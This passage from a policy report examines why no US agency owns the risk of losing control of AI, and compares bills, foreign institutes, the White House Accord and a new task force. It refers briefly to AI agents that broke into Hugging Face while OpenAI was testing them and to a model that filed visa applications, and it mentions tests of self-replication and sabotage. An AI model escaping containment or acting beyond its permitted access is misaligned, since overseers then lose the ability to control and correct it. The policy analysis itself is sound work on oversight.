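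| NIST, NSA and CISA, for a "control incident": significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | Yes | Doubtful, since the model used a public form |
| European code: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Arguably, until OpenAI contained the agents | Probably not |
| Somani and colleagues: oversight fails, with potentially catastrophic consequences | Oversight failed, but a catastrophe was unlikely | No |
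| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | Probably not, since OpenAI could still constrain the agents | No |
| Stix and colleagues: three degrees | Probably the mildest, "deviation" | "Deviation" at most |
| 2026 *International AI Safety Report*: regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No | No |
| California's law: loss of control that causes death or injury | No | No |

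The visa applications do not meet the definition used here, because Anthropic could have stopped the model at any time if it had been watching. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closer, because the barriers meant to confine the agents had failed, and OpenAI did not know about their behaviour until 20 July and so could not correct it before then. Someone could reasonably call that a brief loss of control.

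The OpenAI incident probably still falls short of a loss of control, because OpenAI appears to have been able to contain its agents once it looked for them. It was a failure of containment and supervision. It would have been a loss of control if the agents had resisted, or had kept running on computers that OpenAI could not reach. Both incidents involved misaligned AI, at least in the modest sense that the models pursued aims their developers had not intended.

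The warning scale of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is also hard to apply. It gives a low level to warning signs that appear only in controlled tests and higher levels to incidents in real use. An official could put the break-in at Hugging Face at level 1 because it began in a test, or at level 4 because it caused measurable harm in the real world.

An emergency plan that began only with a clear loss of control would not have applied to any of these events. In aviation, by contrast, pilots and controllers report near misses and investigators study them, because people would die if investigators waited for a crash. The October practices apply the same idea to AI, but they are voluntary.

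## Did the lack of an owner cause the difference in attention?

No agency was responsible for loss of control, and from 2023 to 2025 it received fewer tasks, tests and staff than biological misuse, for which several agencies were responsible. One explanation is that agencies take up new problems that fit their existing missions, so the work on AI went to risks that their staff could already work on. If so, making an agency responsible for loss of control should produce more work on it. But officials may have neglected the subject for other reasons, such as doubting that the danger was real, in which case a new agency might achieve little.

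### Why agencies prefer familiar problems

The best-known version of this argument is in Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The paper gives three explanations for President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, after the Soviet Union placed missiles there: strategic calculation, what the government's organisations were able to do, and bargaining among his advisers.

The organisational explanation is the relevant one for AI. Allison pictured the government as a loose alliance of departments, each with a narrow set of problems and its own procedures. A president can choose only among actions that some department has prepared. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a quick "surgical" air strike on the missile sites, but the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and preventing any retaliation would have taken at least 500 flights. In 2023, Biden could ask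 for a report on AI and biological weapons because the CWMD Office already employed people who could write one.

Allison described these patterns as tendencies with many exceptions. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the logic of all three explanations and concluded that they needed "substantial reformulation". The theory is therefore a reason to look for such an effect in AI policy, but it cannot show there was one.

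The political scientist James Q. Wilson added that agencies may turn down work they could do. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he argued that each agency builds its culture around its most important tasks. A policy consultant who writes as davekasten concludes from the book that agencies would usually rather keep doing what they already do than gain power. He retells Wilson's account of the Social Security Administration, whose staff took pride in paying pensions on time. When Congress also put them in charge of disability benefits, they had to judge who was really disabled. They missed deadlines and morale collapsed. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, even though the programme made up two-thirds of its budget.

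If Wilson is right, money alone might not persuade a biodefence office or a cyber agency to work on AI systems that evade control. The FBI, for instance, did not want funds for narcotics cases, because its agents could not "solve" drug trafficking the way they could solve a kidnapping. Loss of control has the same drawback, since an agency that prevents it has no arrest or finished product to point to.

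A clear mission does not guarantee attention either. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) applies Wilson's ideas to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather could make the seals in the rocket motors fail. A NASA manager rejected the warning, and the agency's top executives never heard it.

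The closest parallel to AI comes from nuclear war planning. A nuclear weapon destroys a city by fire as well as by blast. Eden's *Whole World on Fire* explains how US planners learned to predict blast damage very well but made no similar progress on fire. The Air Force believed in precision bombing, so its experts studied how to knock down particular targets. Experts outside the military had the same priorities. Planners came close to including fire damage in the early 1990s but in the end did not.

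Nuclear planners neglected fire damage even though they knew Hiroshima had burned, so organisations can neglect a risk that nobody doubts. But the planners also argued that fire was too unpredictable to model. A similar argument applies to loss of control, which is harder to test for than biological misuse. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether the work was too difficult or the organisation had never learned how to do it.

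### Clearer evidence about biology

The most obvious alternative explanation is that officials paid more attention to risks with stronger evidence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took this position in 2025 when he told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". People had made and used biological weapons before, but no AI system had escaped human control.

But the evidence that AI made biological attacks easier was also thin. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The two groups' plans were about equally workable. That month OpenAI also reported a trial with 100 biology experts and students, in which access to GPT-4 improved people's answers slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Biden had assigned the biology tasks in his 2023 executive order, before these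 results came out and before anyone had published much evidence of this kind.

The evidence therefore differed, but by less than the tasks did. Officials knew what a pathogen could do and roughly which steps an attacker had to take, so they only needed to ask how much AI helped with each step.

Uuk and colleagues argue that loss of control will tend to look less well supported than risks with a simpler chain of causes, even if it is just as dangerous. Researchers also cannot responsibly run some of the most informative tests, such as releasing a capable model to see whether anyone can regain control of it. Uuk and colleagues therefore want regulators to expect different kinds of evidence for different risks. They also warn against diverting resources from better-evidenced dangers, and point out that some tests are useful for both. For example, testing whether a model can copy itself is useful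 whether the model would do so on a criminal's instructions or without any instruction.

### Companies, advocates and presidents

Another possible explanation is that the people who briefed officials put biological risks first. In July 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. He said the dangers of autonomous AI were further off. Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, brought a prop when he briefed officials on AI and pandemics. Time described the prop as a powerful illustration of how far AI had lowered the barriers to making a biological weapon.

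Yet officials heard about loss of control just as early. In March 2023 an open letter cited the risk of losing control of civilisation in its call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that rogue AI systems might escape human control, testified at the same Senate hearing as Amodei.

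So the order in which people raised the two subjects explains little. But the biosecurity specialists had an advantage in what they asked for. They had spent years on proposals, such as screening DNA orders, that officials could assign to a department with a deadline. The open letter asked companies to stop work, which no department could order. Ownership partly explains this advantage, because the government had been funding biodefence research since long before chatbots existed.

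Presidents may also have chosen to give biology more attention. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made a similar objection to Allison in 1972, arguing that presidents appoint department heads and decide whom to consult, so departments get their way mainly on matters that the president ignores.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Biden then signed an order that did not tell any official to study how an AI system might escape control. Reed's story is weak evidence of what Biden thought, but it suggests that a president's concern about loss of control was not enough to get anyone assigned to work on it.

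Trump chose different advisers and revoked Biden's order, but his Action Plan still warned that AI could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens, as quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. The focus on biology therefore did not depend on one president's preferences. It may have continued because both administrations could draw on the same weapons laboratories and biodefence staff, but each could also have concluded independently that the threat was serious.

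### Whether loss of control deserved a low priority

Many experts would say that the government got its priorities roughly right. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be severe. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will use them.

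The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the sceptics' case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and companies to control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that nobody knows whether the risk is zero, whereas astronomers can estimate the odds of a rare event such as an asteroid strike. They also worry that strict controls on AI could concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

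Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that it was too early to work out how to control machines much cleverer than people when nobody had a design for one cleverer than a house cat. He compared the effort to demanding in 1925 that engineers make jet airliners safe. If he was right, an agency set up in 2023 would have spent its money studying machines too different from the ones it would eventually need to control.

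These arguments depend heavily on whether the dangerous systems will resemble today's. The break-ins of 2026 weakened the assumption that companies would reliably keep their agents contained, though they did not show that an AI system could resist a determined effort to stop it. LeCun's comparison also applies less well to an office that mainly tests models, because such an office could change its tests as the technology changed.

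*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would, within five years, cause a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society.

| Risk | If governments and companies carry on as now | With practical, affordable precautions |
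|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

The experts put misuse ahead of misaligned AI by only about four percentage points, and the uncertainty range for weapons and cyberattacks ran from 15% to 27.5%. They expected precautions to reduce both risks by a similar amount. These figures would justify giving misaligned AI somewhat less attention than weapons and cyberattacks combined, but not giving it almost none.

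The survey has weaknesses as a test of the government's priorities. Experts gave estimates only for risks in their own field, so the people who rated misaligned AI were those who study it and presumably take it seriously. Their estimates are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe produced far lower estimates. The survey also came two years after the executive order. Katja Grace and colleagues had surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, when Biden signed the order. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That survey did not separate loss of control from other causes, but its results make it hard to argue that experts had agreed to dismiss the danger.

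A sceptic and a worried official could both read the 19 studies reviewed by Uuk and colleagues and reasonably disagree about whether to spend money on loss of control. Uuk and colleagues rated eight properties linked to loss of control, then checked how the ratings would change with stricter or more lenient marking. The evidence for six of the eight would be rated "speculative" under strict marking, while two, agency and strategic deception, would be rated "highly plausible" under lenient marking.

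### Comparing risks within the United States

If ownership mattered, other AI risks should also have drawn work when an established agency was responsible for them and little when none was, however strong or weak the evidence.

| Risk | Established agency in 2023 | Public evidence that AI added to it | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Several | Thin and disputed | Gave many tasks and ran some tests |
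| Cyberattacks | Several, including CISA and the NSA | Moderate | Gave many tasks and ran the most tests |
| Nuclear weapons | The Energy Department's nuclear agency | Very little | Ran classified tests and requested $37 million for the agency's AI work |
| Fake images, audio and video | No clear one | Plentiful | Gave the Commerce Department a task with a deadline |
| Evasion of human control | None | Thin and mostly artificial | Required some company reports, and later asked AISI for tests |

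Cyber risk fits the theory, because agencies were responsible for it and it received both tasks and tests. But that attention could also have come from the evidence for the risk. Language models could already write working code in 2023, and it was easy to see how that might help a hacker.

Nuclear weapons are a better test because the public had seen almost no evidence that AI made a bomb easier to build. The main obstacle is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. The nuclear agency still began testing Anthropic's model in April 2024. It had the scientists, the secret information and the legal duty to protect that information. Officials also had reason to check because a nuclear war would be so destructive, but the severity of losing control of AI would have been an equally good reason to study that risk.

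The response to AI-generated fake media weakens the theory. No federal agency had a clear mission to deal with AI-generated images and recordings, yet the 2023 order gave the Commerce Secretary 240 days to report on ways to label and detect them. Millions of people had already seen such fakes, and an election was coming. A president could evidently assign work on a risk that no agency was responsible for when the evidence was clear and the political pressure was strong. However, the task partly fit NIST's usual work on standards.

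The owner also does not have to be a single agency. Responsibility for biodefence was divided among agencies, but the CWMD Office still wrote its report. Having some staff who already knew the subject seems to have mattered more than having one official in charge.

### What other governments did

Britain, the European Union and China all included loss of control in official documents on AI, but they gave responsibility for it to very different bodies.

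| Government and body | Powers over AI companies | Money | Main work on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AISI, later CAISI | None, so companies must agree to tests | Up to $10 million a year, for all subjects | A few tests of AI development |
| Britain: UK AISI | None, so companies must agree to tests | About £66 million a year, for all subjects | Tests of self-replication and sabotage, and research grants |
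| European Union: AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models, order restrictions and impose fines | About €9 million for outside technical help in 2025, for several risks | Supervision of companies' own assessments |
| China: standards committee and internet regulator | The regulator requires checks before public release | Unknown | Mainly voluntary guidance |

Britain is the closest comparison to the United States. The two governments announced their institutes a day apart in November 2023, and both institutes tested models from the same few developers.

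But the British government said in UK AISI's founding document that the institute would test AI systems for loss of control, as well as for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, effects on society, and security. UK AISI grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its yearly budget of $80–90 million was close to what IFP thinks CAISI would need to do its whole job.

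This produced work with no published American equivalent. In April 2025 UK AISI published RepliBench, 20 groups of tasks that cover the steps a model would need to take to copy itself and keep running. The best models could rent computers and steal model files that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. In July UK AISI launched a programme with foreign governments and companies to fund research on alignment and control with more than £15 million. UK AISI also built the simulated AI company in which testers look for sabotage.

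UK AISI continued this work after a change of government. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the announcement stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The United States made a similar change that June. By then UK AISI had specialists in autonomous systems and control who could carry on with their research, while the American centre had few, if any.

Britain's example suggests that a body with a clear mandate and enough money attracts more work on loss of control. Britain provided both, so its example does not show how much each contributed. UK AISI also tested for biological and cyber risks from the start, so the work on loss of control added to these older subjects rather than replacing them.

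The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves among the possible dangers of the largest general-purpose models. The code of practice that followed in 2025 gives loss of control the same standing as CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it meets the act's binding requirements. Companies that sign must write a safety framework before they put a model on the market, and the framework must define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached.

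The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies and has far stronger powers than either institute. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its recall. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help assessing risks from AI models, with a separate contract for loss of control.

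The European rules have therefore led to work on loss of control, though companies do most of it. The rules also fit the theory because no powerful established programme pushed the drafters to focus on biology. The Commission had health agencies but no biological weapons laboratories or federal police. But the choice of drafters may matter just as much. Independent experts wrote the code, and Bengio chaired one of the groups. A panel of sceptics with the same powers and budget might have left out loss of control.

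In China, officials have named the risk without creating a body to deal with it. The national standards committee for cybersecurity, known as TC260, and the national computer emergency response centre published an AI safety framework in 2024. The framework recognises the loss of human control as a danger, and its 2025 update made preventing it a principle of governance. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. None of the three American documents on AI went that far.

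But the framework is not binding. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, does have power, because companies must pass a security assessment before they offer certain AI services to the public. But those assessments check, among other things, whether a service upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. A 2025 technical standard covers 31 categories of risk, mostly about content, fairness and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security faults, with much less on preventing catastrophes.

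The regulator already policed what people could read online, and it applied the same approach to AI, much as Wilson would expect. Detailed thresholds for loss of control came from outside the ministries. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published them in a voluntary framework in July 2025. The company DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication but has not published the results. Chinese agencies may also do relevant work in secret, so the public record probably understates what they know.

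South Korea also named the risk in a new institute's mandate. Uuk and colleagues contrast its AI Safety Institute, whose remit includes loss of control, with CAISI, which focuses on CBRN weapons and cyber risks. They treat the difference as a judgement about priorities, but that judgement could equally have been a cause or a result of the differences between the institutions.

### Whether doubt came before the missing agency

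Officials who think a danger is unlikely have little reason to create an agency for it, and they will also order few tests. The lack of an owner and the lack of attention would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

This cannot explain biology's advantage, because Congress and earlier presidents had built the biodefence agencies in response to anthrax, Iraq and pandemics. Their staff were available in 2023 regardless of what officials believed about chatbots.

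Concern about a risk may also lead a government to create an owner for it, and this is a more serious possibility for loss of control. In Britain, belief in the danger clearly came first. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in April 2023 that called for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". Two months later the government chose him to lead the taskforce that became UK AISI. Some of the institute's later work on loss of control must reflect the views of the people who set it up.

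In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that people might lose control of AI completely only in the most unlikely and extreme cases, and that nobody should lose sleep over it. He still set up the AI Safety Institute. Governments often prepare for improbable disasters, so thinking a loss of control unlikely does not by itself explain why the United States made no agency responsible for it.

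Concern about the risk was also not enough without a mandate to study it. Wasil and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%. Yet none of the tests the institute published that year looked for deception or sabotage. Christiano had a small budget and, until the memorandum of October 2024, no instruction to study loss of control.

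Doubt about the risk and the lack of a responsible agency probably reinforced each other. Without one, the government ran few tests, so officials had little evidence of their own. In 2025 they could then tell CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, which excluded loss of control because nobody in government had tried to demonstrate it.

In 2026, outside events interrupted this circle. Allison expected organisations to change gradually most of the time and sharply after a crisis. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices on control incidents, and a White House task force took up the subject, within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face. Attention rose before anyone owned the risk, which counts against the strongest version of the theory. But it rose only after AI agents had broken into other organisations, whereas the nuclear agency had begun testing for its risk without waiting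 for an incident.

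## Who should be responsible for loss of control?

By December 2026, the federal government had not made any agency responsible for loss of control. Members of Congress had proposed giving the job to existing departments, and others wanted a new regulator or an office in the White House. President Trump had set up a temporary task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose recommendations were due early in 2027.

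### How the candidates compare

The table measures each candidate against the six marks of an owner. It rates existing bodies on what they had for this risk in late 2026, and the others on what they could have if Congress passed a suitable law.

| Candidate | Mission | Own money | Expert staff | Means of testing | Response plan | Named official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger CAISI | Broad, but set by the Commerce Secretary | Little, shared with other risks | A small team of AI testers | Yes, if companies agree | None | A director, though the post had no permanent holder |
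| Energy Department | None | None for this risk | Many scientists, few who study AI control | Laboratories and supercomputers, but no right to see models | Nuclear emergencies only | The Secretary |
| Homeland Security | To assess catastrophic risks | None for this risk | Cyber and disaster specialists | Very little | General plans only | The Secretary |
| White House office | Whatever Congress wrote | Usually small | Mostly borrowed | None | Could write one but not carry it out | A director |
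| New regulator | Whatever Congress wrote | Yes | Would have to recruit | A legal right to test | Would have to write one | The agency's head |
| Shared duties with a named lead | Divided | Each agency's own | Each agency's own | Divided | Needs a joint plan | The lead official |

Congress can supply a mission, money and a named official in a single law. Expert staff and the ability to run tests take longer to build, so it makes sense to start with a body that already has some of them.

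### The Commerce Department

CAISI already tests frontier models, so it would have the least to learn. In 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced a bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, to establish the institute in law. A Senate committee approved it and a House committee approved a similar bill, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Both bills would have left testing voluntary. IFP's proposed $84 million budget would give CAISI more money but no power to compel companies.

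If Congress wrote CAISI's mission into law, a commerce secretary could no longer change the center's priorities by issuing a statement, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. The law could also list loss of control among the subjects CAISI covers and let its staff examine models that companies use internally but have not released.

Companies may cooperate with CAISI partly because it cannot punish them. If its testers could block a release, companies might show them less and dispute the results. Congress could avoid this by leaving the tests with CAISI and giving enforcement to another part of the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security got a model withdrawn within hours by sending Anthropic a letter in June 2026.

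In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that called for government oversight of the most capable AI models. The oversight would cover the hardware used to train the models, their development, and their release, which would require a licence. The senators suggested giving this work to a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

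They limited the framework to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. That December they introduced a bill with Senator Maggie Hassan, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which also focused on weapons and cyberattacks. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to check developers' safeguards before a model's release, with the power to block the model if the safeguards were inadequate. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

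The office would have had more power over AI companies than any existing agency, but loss of control was outside its remit. It might have reduced the danger indirectly, for example by making companies protect their models better. But if a model had deceived its developers without helping anyone build a weapon or attack a computer, the office would have had no clear reason to act.

### The Energy Department and the military

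The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, covers loss of control. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

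The programme would estimate the likelihood of loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, adversaries using AI as a weapon, and damage to civil liberties and the job market. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

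The department has the computers, secure buildings and cleared staff for this work. But it also wants to use AI to speed up scientific research, and an agency that promotes a technology may be too lenient with it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress decided to split it, partly for this reason. Supporters of the bill can reply that its seven-year limit and required plan would let Congress move the work elsewhere once it knew more.

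Another weakness of the bill is that its ban applies to the release of a model, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. The department could have asked for information about a model at that stage, but the bill does not clearly let it stop a dangerous test.

Congress did pass a narrower measure. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has to plan how the department would adopt and govern AI more advanced than any now in use, and how it would limit the risks. This includes artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

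This gives two senior officials a reason to think about losing control of military AI, but no authority over a company's models. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

| Proposal | Who would do the work | Does it cover loss of control? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney framework, April 2024 | One of four possible bodies | No | Led to the bill below |
| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, December 2024 | New office in the Commerce Department | No | Lapsed in January 2025 |
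| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Energy Department | Yes | Not law; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
| Section 1535 of the 2026 defence authorisation act | Pentagon committee | Partly, for the military's own AI | Law since December 2025; report due 31 January 2027 |

Hawley and Blumenthal could reintroduce their bill in the next Congress. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that Democrats won majorities in the November elections and will probably investigate the AI companies. But Trump could veto a bill, and he opposed new AI regulation throughout the autumn.

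### Homeland Security

No bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's supports a role for the Department of Homeland Security, but the department already has related duties. A 2022 law sponsored by Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman required it to assess global catastrophic risks, and CNAS wants the department's cyber agency, CISA, to update its incident instructions for AI. Since the department also includes FEMA, it could become responsible for the response plan without much new law.

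The department would do much worse at prevention. It has few people who can examine a frontier model, and it had just broken up the office that wrote its report on AI and weapons. Its defenders could reply that the agency in charge of the response need not also do the testing. FEMA can prepare for hurricanes without forecasting them because the National Weather Service does that. If Homeland Security had a similar arrangement with CAISI, the two would need to agree on what warning would oblige the department to act.

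### A White House office or a new regulator

The interagency body in Romney's framework could be a permanent White House office, with the pandemic office as one model. Its director could press every department for answers, but the office had almost no staff within two years of opening, because a president who loses interest in an office can leave it empty.

The Office of the National Cyber Director is a more encouraging model. Congress created it in January 2021 and required the Senate to confirm its director. It has survived two changes of president, and its current director, Sean Cairncross, is working on AI. Still, an office like this would have to rely on another agency to test models or switch them off.

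A new regulator could have that power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license advanced models. Gladstone AI made a similar proposal in its report for the State Department. A licensing agency could inspect a company before anything went wrong, refuse permission for a risky training run and order the company to stop. It could therefore deal with incidents that begin inside a company, unlike most of the other options.

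A new AI regulator might take years to write rules and hire staff, and the technology could change a lot in that time. One answer is to transfer people from existing agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975 with staff and rules from the old Atomic Energy Commission. CAISI could give an AI regulator a similar start, though it has far fewer people.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the administration will let the leading AI companies form a self-regulatory organisation. This is a private body that sets rules for its members, and his model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. He also wants companies that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups to join, and a national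 laboratory to help decide what the organisation measures.

This would be quicker than creating an agency and could draw on people who already understand the models. But the stockbrokers' body answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which generally has to approve its rules. An AI version would have no federal regulator above it unless Congress or the President provided one. Nguyen expects the government to consider whether it needs further powers over the new body.

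### Shared duties under a named lead

The government already divides its work on AI security among many agencies. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the White House as the centre of this work, under an executive order and a national security memorandum from 2026. It adds that neither document mentioned export controls, which became a big part of the debate within weeks.

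Sharing the work would let each agency stick to what it does well. CAISI could test models, CISA could help the victims of a break-in, and the FBI could investigate anyone who released a dangerous model on purpose. But GAO's criticism of biodefence would apply here too, since a lead official who controls no money and cannot settle disputes may achieve little.

Even so, this is probably the most practical option if Congress fills two gaps. CAISI needs a legal right to examine models before release, and one Senate-confirmed official needs a written response plan that the other agencies must follow. Both changes are much smaller than creating a new regulator, and neither requires a department to learn an unfamiliar job. They would not allow the government to forbid a dangerous training run, so Congress would have to decide separately whether to grant that power.

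### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and it makes each company responsible for controlling its own models through what the text calls four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments. Each company will:

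- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems

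The commitment on hacking clearly covers break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. It also applies during training, which makes it broader in this respect than either Romney's bill or Hawley and Blumenthal's. If the companies keep their promises, they should notice their agents' behaviour sooner. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic found the visa applications only when it reviewed old test records.

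But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires a company to tell the government what it finds. The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. An auditor who depends on a company for work may hesitate to criticise it, and if two companies use different tests, outsiders cannot compare their results.

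Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would set up its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards, and it will aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance. These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, though the agreement has no penalty for missing one.

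The signers accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If Congress did so, it could let a regulator use the auditors' findings as evidence. Until then, the Accord gives companies duties but does not make any federal agency accountable for the outcome.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other senior officials. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The group's stated task is to coordinate the government's effort to keep America ahead in AI while protecting the interests of Americans.

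At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and divided up its work. The table combines the accounts in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

| Leader | Regular job | Part in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Overall lead; carrying out the Accord, with Sean Cairncross |
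| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce | Critical infrastructure |

None of the four leaders is from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, the existing departments most likely to take on loss of control. Kupor leads the work on critical infrastructure, which is CISA's speciality. His own office could help by making it easier for agencies to hire AI specialists.

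The Force did take up loss of control, under a different name. It asked the President's council of science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to be the White House's lead adviser on AI, will direct the study. The 2023 executive order also grouped control with biology and hacking in its definition of dangerous models, but nobody was then required to write about it.

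The deadline for the Force's own recommendations is uncertain. MeriTalk (2026) says the Force has 120 days to submit them to the President. If the period began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, it ends on 1 February 2027. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the charter's adoption, which gives 12 February.

The Force's powers are even less clear. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* observed in early October that nothing the White House had released gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether he could review models or set safety standards. Clayton received a working group on the Accord at the first meeting, but according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*,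 the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The leaders have powers in their regular jobs, but none of them can order a company to stop training a model merely because it has become hard to control. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which mainly focus on other countries. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and sue them over unfair or deceptive practices. Michael helps decide which technology the military develops, so AI companies that want its business have a reason to listen to him.

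Clayton seems to want the government to have more authority. After the visa applications came to light, he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and told AI companies that they were responsible for what their products did. MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reporting. But a general duty to report would probably need an act of Congress, as the duty to report cyber incidents did in 2022.

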